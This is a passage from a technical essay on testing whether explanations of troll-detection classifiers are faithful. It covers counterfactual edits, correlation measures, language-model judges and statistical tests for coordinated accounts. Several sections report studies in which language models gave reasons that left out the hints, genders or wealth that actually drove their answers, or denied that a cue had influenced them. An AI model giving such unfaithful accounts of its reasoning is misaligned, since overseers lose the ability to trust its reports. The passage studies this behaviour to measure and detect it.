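To test a written summary, a tester has to split it into statements and check each one for grounding (whether it is true of the account) and faithfulness (whether what it describes affected the score). The tester can't check the summary by deleting its words from the timeline, because the summary is new text.

Suppose a more careful generator had written this about the Ohio account: "The account presents itself as a mother in Ohio. It repeatedly questions the vote count. It posts in short bursts." All three statements are true, but suppose the classifier relies mostly on the space before the exclamation marks. The tester changes one feature of the account at a time and rescores the account after each change.

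| What the tester changes | In the summary? | New score (was 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| The author's home, from Ohio to Ontario | Yes | 0.88 |
| Doubts about the vote count, rewritten as complaints about potholes | Yes | 0.82 |
| The times of the posts | Yes | 0.92 |
| The space before exclamation marks | No | 0.35 |
| Posts about school, rewritten as posts about gardening | No | 0.91 |

The summary is fully grounded, but it leaves out the one thing that would have cleared the account. A summary can also make a false statement about something that did affect the score. For example, it might mention posts in Russian when the posts are really in Bulgarian. If translating those posts into English lowers the score to 0.60, their language contributed to the score even though the summary misidentified it.

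A flag can also be wrong even when the reasons given for it are grounded. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had five language models search computer logs for signs of a break-in, and examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the models raised. In 18 of them, the stated reasons relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. One such name belonged to a real scheduled task, "clear_logs", which sounds like an intruder covering their tracks. The researchers did not rerun the models with the task renamed, so it is unknown whether the name caused the alarm or was only used to justify it.

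### Changing one attribute at a time

Renaming the task would have been a counterfactual test. For the Ohio account's stated country, the test runs as follows:

1. Choose an attribute and a new value for it. Here the country changes from the United States to Canada.
2. Edit every post that states or implies the old value, and nothing else.
3. Score the edited timeline and record how far the score moved.
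4. Generate several summaries of both versions, because a generator may give different reasons each time.
5. Record how often the summaries give the country as a reason for the flag. "A mother in Ohio" in passing is weaker than "its claim to be in Ohio is suspicious".
6. Compare the movement in the score with the mentions.

A faithful summary mentions the country if and only if the country affected the score. A summary can therefore fail by omitting an attribute that mattered or by citing one that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same criterion as a training signal, rewarding a model when its explanation mentions a change if and only if the change affected the decision.

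The second step is hard because changing only the country can make the account incoherent. A mother in Ontario who keeps asking who counts the ballots in Ohio is unusual, and the score may change because of that mismatch rather than the country itself. Changing the ballot posts as well would make the account coherent, but then either attribute could explain a change in the score.

Language is even harder to test, because translating a post also changes its length and style. Suppose 40 of the account's posts were in Russian and the tester translated them into English. Translation software might well remove the space before an exclamation mark, too. One control is to translate 40 of the English posts into Russian and back. If this alone moves the score by 0.15, the tester should not attribute that much of the original change to language.

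A tester can also ask the summary generator to propose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models succeeded more consistently. The generator could likewise complete the sentence "the score would fall below 0.80 if…", and the platform could test the proposed edit in seconds.

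### From single edits to a measure

An early version of the test, introduced by Atanasova and colleagues in 2023, inserts a random word into the input. If the word changes the model's answer and the new explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation fails. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. The model assigned a probability of 99.8 per cent to "can't tell". When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model assigned 93.8 per cent to "yes", and its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

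The same group had already found two faults in this pass-or-fail version in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024). An explanation that repeats the whole input can never fail, because it mentions everything. The test also ignores large changes in probability that don't change the answer. With a flagging threshold of 0.80, a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 would count, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.81 would not. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) notes that a score averaged over all edits is near its maximum whenever few edits change the answer, because edits that leave the answer unchanged can't count as failures.

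The remedy that Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024 is the correlational counterfactual test. It measures the impact of each edit by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over the possible labels y. With two labels, and a score that gives the probability of one of them, the formula gives the size of the change in the score. The test result is the correlation between impact and mention, where a mention counts as 1 and an omission as 0. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the mentions carry no information about impact.

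In the table above, the five impacts are 0.04, 0.10, 0, 0.57 and 0.01. The summary mentions the first three, and the correlation is −0.55. A summary that cited the exclamation marks and the vote count would get 0.72, and one that cited only the exclamation marks 0.99. For a summary that listed all five, the correlation would be undefined, since the mentions never vary. (Five edits to one account are far too few for a real test. In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues used 20,000 edits for each dataset.)

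Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a similar correlation but edit whole concepts, such as a person's age or wealth, with a second language model doing the rewriting. For each concept they compute two numbers. The causal effect is

CE = average of D(P′ ‖ P)

where P is the distribution of the model's answers to the original question, P′ is the distribution after an edit, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. The average is over the alternative values of the concept. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations, for the original and edited questions together, that imply the concept mattered. Faithfulness on one question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

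One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were:

| Concept | CE | EE |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation of these numbers is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions, since three concepts are too few for a reliable estimate. The 90 per cent interval still runs from −0.92 to 0.28. GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity, but once the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often picked the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had evidently made it cautious, but none of its explanations included that as a reason.

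On the same question, the older GPT-3.5 had a respectable correlation of 0.72, even though wealth had a sizeable effect (0.28) and only 2 per cent of its explanations mentioned it. If the explanation for a flagged account left out nationality in the same way, a good overall correlation would not make up for the omission. Evaluations should therefore report results for each attribute alongside the average.

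Correlations also depend on what share of the edits change the decision. Suppose a generator mentions 80 per cent of the edited attributes that change the decision and 20 per cent of those that don't. The formula that Siegel and colleagues derive for yes-or-no impacts gives a correlation of 0.60 if half the edits change the decision, but only about 0.15 if one does for every 100 that don't. On one of their tasks, only 1.4 per cent of edits changed a model's answer, and edits to a 400-post timeline would probably change the decision about as rarely. A platform would do better to report separately what percentage of each kind of attribute the generator mentions.

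Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models, and larger ones gave more faithful explanations on every measure. The tasks tested common sense, where an accurate model has little incentive to give a misleading explanation, so they warn that the results may overstate faithfulness in models that rely on something people would disapprove of. A troll classifier that relied on an author's nationality would be one example.

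### What language models leave out of their reasons

The evidence on omissions comes from language models explaining their own answers to questions, not flags on accounts. Turpin and colleagues established the problem in 2023. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin's team added weak evidence to ambiguous questions about two people, making one person a slightly more plausible answer. In some cases, the models made a socially biased choice and cited the added evidence to justify it.

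In a similar, simple example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. More than 80 per cent of the explanations cited traits or skills, and most cited age, but none cited gender.

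By 2025, researchers had turned to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main result from that year, from a study in which Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

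Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and its working acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so frequent disclosure is possible. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was 79.4 per cent for a supposedly stolen answer key but 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

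DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, went from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model, so the figures from the two studies don't show that models became more open.

An analyst usually sees a model's final answer but not its reasoning. In a companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words associated with the hint. Of the 10,506 cases, 55.4 per cent had these words only in the reasoning, 32.4 per cent had them in both, and 11.8 per cent had them in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but in none of its 819 answers.

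The omission is not necessarily concealment. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and, as Young describes it, did not ask for their reasons, so an answer of just "B" leaves out the hint along with everything else. A generator that had to give reasons would probably leave out less, but the gap between the models' reasoning and their answers is still a good reason to keep the reasoning wherever a reasoning model writes the summaries.

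Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, had models make forced choices, such as which of two groups of people to save, and added a cue favouring one group, for example that people in a recent survey preferred it. Sometimes the cue backfired and the model chose that group less often. The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the choice and whether it had. In 78 per cent of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect.

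Some of those denials may be correct, because the researchers measured the effect over many trials, and a cue that moves the overall rate by 15 percentage points leaves most individual choices unchanged. But in DeepSeek's few backfires on the life-saving task, 92 per cent of its replies acknowledged that the cue had affected the choice.

Omission rates depend heavily on the model, the kind of influence and the wording of the question, so a platform has to measure its own rate for flagged accounts rather than rely on one from a quiz.

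### Predicting the decision on an altered account

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests will become less useful because stronger models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. It proposes measuring simulatability instead, which is how well a reader of an explanation can predict what the model will do.

The crudest version asks someone to guess from the summary whether the classifier flagged the account. Like the measure behind CDRBot's clues, it rewards a summary for stating the verdict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this by asking about an altered input. The reader sees the original input, the model's decision and the altered input, and predicts the new decision, first without the explanation and then with it. Because the reader knows the original decision both times, an explanation gains nothing just by repeating it. The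 measure is

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of readers' prediction errors that the summary removes. If readers correctly predict the new decision for 70 per cent of altered accounts without the summary and 79 per cent with it, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly medical and business records, with other language models as the readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers predict its decisions, with gains between 11 and 37 per cent. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped,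 it swerved and again killed the men.

The paper also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that another model's lack, but another model can produce most of the gain by guessing sensible reasons. This is encouraging for summaries written by a separate generator, as long as the classifier's reasons are sensible, because the generator would not guess a reason like the exclamation marks.

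Two adjustments would improve this test for flags. A summary can help readers predict the outcome without explaining the decision. For example, "the evidence is overwhelming" suggests that small edits won't clear the account. Showing readers the score of 0.92 in both conditions would remove most of that advantage. The tester should also choose altered accounts so that about half of them lose the flag. Otherwise, a reader who always answers "still flagged" will do well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, describe repeating the original answer as a common failure of language-model readers.

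Their results also show that the gain depends on the reader. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model predicted better without help. Explanations also helped people. For the two models, explanations written after the answer were about as useful as step-by-step reasoning written before it, so a summary can be informative even if it is written after the decision. A platform that wants to know whether its summaries help analysts predict the classifier should test them on analysts.

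### What a language-model judge can check

Most of these studies use a language model to read the explanations, as does G-Eval, which scored X-Troll's summaries. Anand and colleagues had a language model judge explanations of attacks that the five models had correctly identified. It rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with a record of what the attackers had done. To compare the judge with people, two of the researchers rated 30 of the same explanations by hand.

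The judge's agreement with the human consensus, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.575, while the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.409. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a person on this task, but that is a modest standard, and 30 explanations leave a wide margin of error. In both comparisons the ratings were within one point of each other 93.3 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of agreement because most of the average ratings were between 4 and 5, which left little room for difference.

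The judge also had an answer key but no information about what drove each model's verdict, so its ratings measure whether an explanation described the attack accurately, which is close to grounding. It rated no explanations of false alarms, which are the ones an analyst most needs to recognize as wrong.

The result can also depend on how a judge interprets "mentioned". Young applied two automated methods to the same cases. One began with a keyword search and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models, and the other asked a single model whether the answer had depended on the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the first method found acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of cases and the second in 53.9 per cent. The first method counted the word "professor" as acknowledgement, whether or not the working relied on the professor's opinion. No one labeled a sample by hand to check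 which method was more accurate.

A correct verdict also doesn't show that the reasons behind it are sound. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked language models whether a person or a machine had written a text, and why. GPT-4o correctly identified 78 of 100 human texts, but three annotators judged its explanation wrong for 37 of the 78. The most common fault was relying on vague or irrelevant features. Some explanations cited features that the text did not have, and others drew illogical conclusions. A judge that marks summaries correctly on a test set could be relying on equally poor reasons, and might fail on a new campaign.

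The annotators assessed whether the reasons were good, not whether the model had actually used them. A language-model judge that scores summaries on how sensible they are would also mark down "this account puts a space before its exclamation marks", even if that was why the classifier flagged the account.

The judge is more reliable when it only has to report whether a summary gives a particular attribute as a reason for the flag, using a written definition that people have tested on a few hundred examples. To find out whether the attribute affected the decision, the tester can edit the account and run the classifier again.

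## Evidence of coordination, and evidence of topic or identity

An explanation can be completely faithful and still give the analyst no evidence of coordination. Suppose edits to the Ohio account confirm that the three highlighted claims produced the score of 0.92. The analyst then knows why the classifier flagged the account, but still can't tell whether it acts with others, because coordination is a relation between accounts and the classifier's input included only one.

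### What one account's posts can show

Imagine two histories for the same 400 posts. In one, a mother in Ohio wrote them. In the other, an employee of a foreign contractor wrote them while colleagues ran fifty more accounts with the same message. A classifier that reads only the text returns 0.92 in both cases, and a faithful rationale highlights the same words in both. No word in the posts can show which history is true. (An operator might slip and paste in an instruction to repost something at nine o'clock, but a detector can't depend on slips.)

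*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) makes the same point about detection in general. Comparing an account with other users can reveal coordination that studying it in isolation can hide, and can show what the group's members have in common.

A faithful rationale for a text classifier can only point to features that correlated with coordination in the training data, such as a topic, a slogan, a claimed nationality or a typing habit. If the highlighted words concern only the author's politics, the analyst learns that the classifier based its flag on politics.

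### Whether campaigns have a language of their own

Developers of text classifiers can reply that campaigns do have recognizable language. Campaign operators share talking points, often write in a second language and repeat themselves. Tian and colleagues argue that each state operation has its own linguistic signature, and their best evidence is that X-Troll can distinguish between campaigns. With no labeled examples of the target task, X-Troll reached an F1 of 0.547 on campaign classification, compared with 0.440 for the same Gemma model with ordinary fine-tuning. The full system reached 0.870.

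However, one of the three campaigns concerned Xinjiang and another concerned NATO, so a classifier could separate those two by subject without learning anything about rhetoric. Masking the names of places, people and organisations and measuring how much of the 0.870 remained would help to show whether the classifier relied on subject or rhetoric, but Tian and colleagues report no such test.

The reply has better support where all the accounts discuss the same subject. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, searched for campaign accounts among about 450,000 that had mentioned Xinjiang or the Uyghurs. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of correct flags averaged over a ranked list of suspects. A model that used only the accounts' hashtags scored 0.17, compared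 with 0.003 for a random ranking, so choice of words is evidence, though weak on its own.

Campaigns pose a harder problem because they imitate their audience and want it to copy them. A genuine user who has come to believe a campaign's message may write much as its troll accounts do. Better language models won't solve this, because the two accounts differ in who runs them.

In the false positive reported for X-Troll, the model flagged a genuine user over phrases such as "human civilization". Tian and colleagues attribute the error to overlap in topic, and describe the phrases as legitimate geopolitical analysis that lacks the systematic discrediting of opponents they associate with trolls. But a genuine commentator on a war could just as easily write about "leaders of the gangs" and "provocations", the phrases highlighted in the real troll's post. Both sets of highlights show what the author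 writes about and how strongly, so an analyst who didn't already know which account was the troll would have little basis for accepting one flag and rejecting the other.

### Choosing the comparison accounts

A classifier learns whatever separates the troll accounts in its training data from the genuine ones, so what it learns depends partly on which genuine accounts the researcher chooses. Suppose 80 per cent of a campaign's accounts mention Xinjiang. If only 0.1 per cent of the genuine accounts do, the troll accounts are 800 times as likely to mention it, and a classifier can rely almost entirely on that word. If the researcher instead chooses genuine accounts that already discuss China's minorities, and 70 per cent of them mention Xinjiang, the word does little to separate the two groups. The rationale would probably change, even though the campaign's posts are the same in both cases.

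Many of the genuine users in X-Troll were chosen at random, so a classifier can easily use topic to tell them from trolls. For the other genuine users, Tian and colleagues focused on posts about specific topics. They don't say whether they also filtered the troll accounts' posts by topic, and Twitter's releases contain everything an account posted. If they didn't, a classifier could have learned to treat off-topic posts, such as chat about football, as a sign of a troll.

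Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, made a more careful comparison for 26 campaigns. They looked for users who had posted the same hashtag as a campaign account on the same day, then collected up to 100 of each user's posts from that day, including posts on other subjects. They still call the choice of a good control group "debatable", and list several remaining differences:

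- The troll accounts' timelines can cover years, while a typical control account's covers a short period.
- In the median campaign, the control accounts used only 31 per cent of the campaign's hashtags.
- Popular hashtags bring in unusually active users.
- Some control accounts may belong to other coordinated groups, such as cryptocurrency spammers, and so have the wrong label.

A classifier could learn any of the first three differences, and a rationale made of highlighted words would show none of them directly.

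Reporting false positives separately for genuine users who discuss the campaign's subject would show how much topic matters, but X-Troll's data are too small for this. Its test set would hold only about six Internet Research Agency accounts and 20 of the genuine accounts collected alongside them. Even if the classifier got all 26 right, the true detection rate could be as low as 61 per cent and the true false-positive rate as high as 14 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent bound for each. Tian and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, but every run used the same split, so the extra runs added no accounts.

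### The same confusion in workplace monitoring

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, measured how far a detector's score reflects who someone is. The setting is workplace monitoring, and the main data are simulated logs of employees, some of whom follow scripts for misusing their access. A language model trains on the ordinary days of workers with no recorded misuse. It then scores a new day by how badly it predicts the text of the log:

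s(x) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens scored, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A high score means the day was hard to predict. But each day's text begins with profile lines, such as the worker's role and simulated personality, before it describes what the worker did. An unusual person can therefore get a high score on a normal day.

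Angdembay left the model unchanged, averaged over only the behaviour lines, and measured how often a day of misuse outscored a normal day of the same person. This rate rose from 0.684 to 0.851, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and improved for 58 of the 70 insiders. The profile lines alone scored 0.523, so they had mostly been adding noise. In the usual evaluation, 99.53 per cent of comparisons are between days of different people, so within-person ranking has very little effect on the score.

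Changing the score did not completely remove the profile's influence. When Angdembay paired a day's behaviour with another worker's profile, the model predicted that behaviour less well. Swapping profiles had not had this effect before the model was trained on the logs. Troll detectors could have a similar problem, because leaving an account's stated nationality out of the highlights, or even out of the score, does not stop it from affecting how the model processes everything else.

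The explanations in this study were features, which are patterns of activity inside the model, selected because they were stronger on days of misuse than in a comparison group. In an exploratory analysis of five insiders, changing the comparison group or giving each person equal weight replaced many of the selected features. The original five features were active on only 14 of 73 held-out days of misuse, and those 14 days came from two people. With so few insiders the exact numbers mean little, but the same could happen with a small set of troll accounts if a few of them wrote most of the posts.

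Angdembay also removed the selected features from the main detector. The model's predictions of behaviour got worse on days of misuse, but no more than on matched normal days. The model therefore used the features, but not specifically for misuse. Without the normal days for comparison, the result would have looked like support for the explanation. The deletion tests for the Ohio account need the same kind of comparison. If removing every mention of ballots lowers a genuine campaigner's score just as much, the classifier depends on the subject, and the highlights don't distinguish the troll from the campaigner.

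The result of a removal test also depends on the control. Angdembay compares each removal with another edit, as similar as possible, that leaves the selected features intact. The two standard measures of similarity either count every neuron's change equally or scale it by the neuron's typical activity. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, changing the measure by at most 18 per cent of the distance between these two was enough to remove at least 58 per cent of the effect, or reverse it.

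This finding needs careful reading because Angdembay knew the result when choosing the direction of each move. Random moves of the same size mostly left the effect intact. Most of the runs also used general-purpose models, not trained detectors. An honest tester would be unlikely to find such a measure by accident, but a developer who wanted a particular verdict could search for one. Angdembay therefore recommends committing to a measure before anyone computes the outcome.

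A simpler version of the problem applies to deleted posts. Deleting the Ohio account's repeated claims lowered its score by 0.61, which is 0.56 more than deleting random posts did. If the tester instead uses other angry political posts as the control, and deleting them lowers the score by 0.50, the difference is only 0.11. Both controls are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a tester who reports only one should say why.

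### Shared actions, tested against chance

Direct evidence of coordination comes from comparing what accounts do. Two accounts may share the same links, repost the same posts, or repeatedly act within seconds of each other. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a group of accounts that posted identical content for one candidate, promoted the same website, and published within five-minute intervals.

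Some overlap happens by chance, so the question is how much to expect. Suppose two accounts each repost 50 posts from a pool of 10,000. If they choose independently and every post is equally likely, the expected number in common is

50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25

About one in five such pairs would share at least one post. If the analyst finds 20 shared posts, that is 80 times the expected number, and the probability of 20 or more by chance is far below 1 in 10^27.

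But posts aren't equally likely to be reposted. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 went viral, and each account took 40 of its 50 reposts from those. The expected overlap is then 40 × 40 / 100 = 16, plus a tiny amount from the rest, and independent accounts would share 20 or more about 7 per cent of the time. So 20 shared reposts are overwhelming evidence of coordination if every post is equally likely to be reposted, but almost no evidence if both accounts mostly repost viral posts. An explanation that gives the overlap without the expected overlap is therefore not much use.

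*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) linked accounts by similar behaviour and left a formal test for chance links to future work. It suggested the approach that Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, use:

1. List which accounts used which items, such as hashtags, links or reposts.
2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is.
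3. Shuffle the connections 1,000 times, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity the same.
4. Count how often a shuffled pair is at least as similar as the real one. That share is the p-value.
5. Correct for the number of pairs, and keep only the significant links.

The correction in the last step matters because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, around 2.5 million of those pairs would look coordinated by chance.

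Timing needs its own comparison. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) keeps each account's actions but redraws their times. One version draws from the account's normal hours, so two people who both post at lunchtime don't look suspicious. This version still overstates the synchrony of people who respond to the same post soon after it appears, as fans do. Another version draws from the times at which anyone acted on the same item, so a rush by the general public doesn't count against the two accounts being compared.

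Pote and colleagues tested their method on the 26 campaigns with control accounts. They scored each account by the largest number of kinds of evidence linking it to any one other account. The median AUC, the probability that a campaign account outranks a control account, was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the app that each account used to post raised it to 0.64. So even with direct evidence of shared actions, most campaign accounts did not stand out clearly. The score is crude because it counts kinds of links and ignores their strength, and some control accounts may themselves be coordinated. Still, the result is a reason not to expect every troll account to leave obvious links.

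### Explaining a flag that rests on links

A flag from a graph of accounts can come with an explanation that names the linked accounts and lists what they shared. For the Ohio account, it might contain the following (all invented):

- The account shares 20 of its 50 reposts with account B and 17 with account C. Given how popular those posts were, chance predicts fewer than two in each case.
- In 14 of the 20 cases, the account and B reposted within a minute of each other.
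- All three accounts post through an app that only nine other users have.

An analyst can open the 20 posts, check the times and look for an innocent reason. The explanation's faithfulness is also easy to test by deleting the shared reposts from the data and running the detector again. If the account is still flagged, the explanation is incomplete. A score as simple as the one Pote and colleagues use is calculated entirely from the named links. A neural network applied to the graph could use much other information, so its explanations would need the same testing as any others.

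Using a graph does not guarantee an explanation of this kind. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, built six networks for each community of accounts, one of which connected accounts that posted the same link within a minute. They reduced each network to seven statistics and trained a classifier on the resulting 42 numbers. Their SHAP analysis found that a large average cluster size in the shared-link network made the classifier more likely to predict a campaign, while high values in the repost network mostly made it less likely to. That helps a researcher understand the classifier, but an analyst can't compare an average cluster size with anything a particular account did.

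An analyst needs evidence of inauthenticity as well as coordination, because genuine people coordinate too. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish coordinated behaviour, an exceptional similarity in what users do, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They also note that viral trends and shared identities can synchronise people who never agreed to act together. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), telling authentic from inauthentic coordination is "still largely unsolved".

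Vargas and colleagues' classifier repeatedly mistook members of the US Congress for a disinformation campaign around the State of the Union address in February 2019, and did the same with British members of parliament on Remembrance Sunday. Fans at an album release or activists on a day of protest would produce the same bursts of activity.

Software can also create links between accounts without the users' knowledge. Pote and colleagues found a family of 33 game apps in the campaign data whose users had complained that the apps followed other accounts from theirs. When the researchers authorised one of the apps from a test account, it followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without notifying them. Someone who only wanted to play a game could therefore have the same suspicious set of actions as strangers.

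Some links are much harder to explain innocently. In one case, 12 Internet Research Agency accounts used five obscure apps. Activity through four of them rose and fell in the same hours, and all of it was reposts, some from real newspapers and some from accounts posing as local news outlets. Other campaigns gave their apps names such as "Twitter for I phone 0", apparently to look like ordinary phone users. Enthusiasm for a cause doesn't explain a disguised app. This kind of evidence is the most valuable to show an analyst because it suggests central control and deception as well as similarity. X no longer lets outside researchers see app data, so in practice only the platform could provide this evidence.

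### Campaigns that the detector has not seen

Link evidence may not carry over to new campaigns when a classifier has to learn which patterns are suspicious. Vargas and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 on later activity from campaigns it had trained on, but 0.71 on campaigns it had not. When about a quarter of the cases in the test on new campaigns were campaigns, only 60 per cent of its flags were right. When a tenth were, this fell to 28 per cent. The campaigns' ways of coordinating had little overlap. The results date from 2020 and come from a simple classifier, but such variety is a problem for any detector that learns from past campaigns.

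Smith and colleagues avoid training on known campaigns. Their method looks for small groups of accounts that share both suspicious traits and hashtags. The traits include having no profile description, having fewer than 100 tweets and posting through an unusual app. The method first finds hashtags whose users have these traits unusually often. It then assumes one large group of ordinary users and a few small groups, and estimates each account's membership with Bayes' rule:

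p(group | traits, hashtags) ∝ p(traits, hashtags | group) × p(group)

In one campaign in the Xinjiang data, 98 per cent of accounts had no profile description, compared with 21 per cent of other accounts, and 93 per cent used the hashtag #xinjiang, compared with 12 per cent. If the two features are independent within each group, the combination is (0.98 / 0.21) × (0.93 / 0.12), or about 36 times, as common in the campaign as outside it. Only about 0.3 per cent of accounts belonged to a campaign, so having both features raises an account's probability of belonging to about 10 per cent. The full model combines many more features like these.

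The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Topic | Random ranking | Traits only | Hashtags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Hong Kong | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Biden and Trump, October 2020 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.083 | 0.13 |

The combination was always better than either part, and the 2025 journal version adds that the method clearly beat two earlier ones that also need no labels. But it scored 0.90 on one topic and 0.13 on another, and a user facing a new campaign can't know in advance which to expect. Single runs also varied so much that the researchers averaged 20 to 40 of them.

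An explanation from this method would list the traits and hashtags that the flagged accounts share. This is more informative than highlighted words from one timeline because it describes a group, but it still shows only that the accounts resemble each other. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that genuine accounts can show the same patterns, and newcomers who join X to support a cause are likely to have short histories, empty profiles and the same favourite hashtags.

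### When machines rewrite the message

Many of the links described so far depend on accounts repeating themselves, and language models make that repetition unnecessary. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much this matters on Telegram, where the unit is a channel that broadcasts to subscribers. They had a language model write fictional campaigns and inserted these into real data from up to 195 public channels, so they knew which channels were coordinated.

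A detector of identical text identified copied campaigns perfectly, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel posted its own paraphrase. A detector of synchronised posting scored at least 0.95 when channels posted within five minutes of each other, but no better than 0.54 when they spread the posts over six hours. Detection based on shared links worked perfectly until the campaign stopped including them. All three changes take the operator almost no effort.

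Comparing the meaning of posts worked better. A model that places English or Russian sentences with similar meanings close together gave an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign in which each channel posted the message four times a day. When each channel posted one vague message a day in its own style, the AUC was still 0.87, but on average only 3 per cent of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. An analyst who reviewed those ten would usually find only genuine channels, each with an explanation that accurately listed its similar posts.

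These errors also varied with the channels' topic and identity. When the threshold was low enough to catch 80 per cent of that quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30 per cent of alternative-geopolitics channels and 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some groups were small (there were eight Israeli channels), so the percentages are rough. The pattern still makes sense, because outlets that relay the same agencies resemble each other whether or not anyone coordinates them.

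When an account is flagged because its posts are similar in meaning to another account's, the explanation should show the matching posts side by side. It should also show how closely posts about the same news match across unrelated channels with the same political outlook. If two unrelated state-aligned outlets normally match just as closely, the similarity is not evidence of a covert campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated version of Telegram, where simulated channels could read the campaign's posts. Some began to restate its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. The simulation exaggerates the difficulty of telling the two apart, since its channels all used the same language model and were far more alike than real ones. But content alone still can't separate a campaign from the people it has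 convinced. They suggest also looking at account history, position in the network over time and the direction of influence. For the Ohio account, that would mean checking whether it raised its doubts about the ballots before the linked accounts did or regularly posted after them.

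## What experiments show about explanations and human reviewers

A list of shared reposts gives the analyst of the Ohio account something to check, but analysts with such a list may not make better decisions. To find out, a researcher can show two groups of reviewers the same flags, include explanations for only one group, and compare their decisions.

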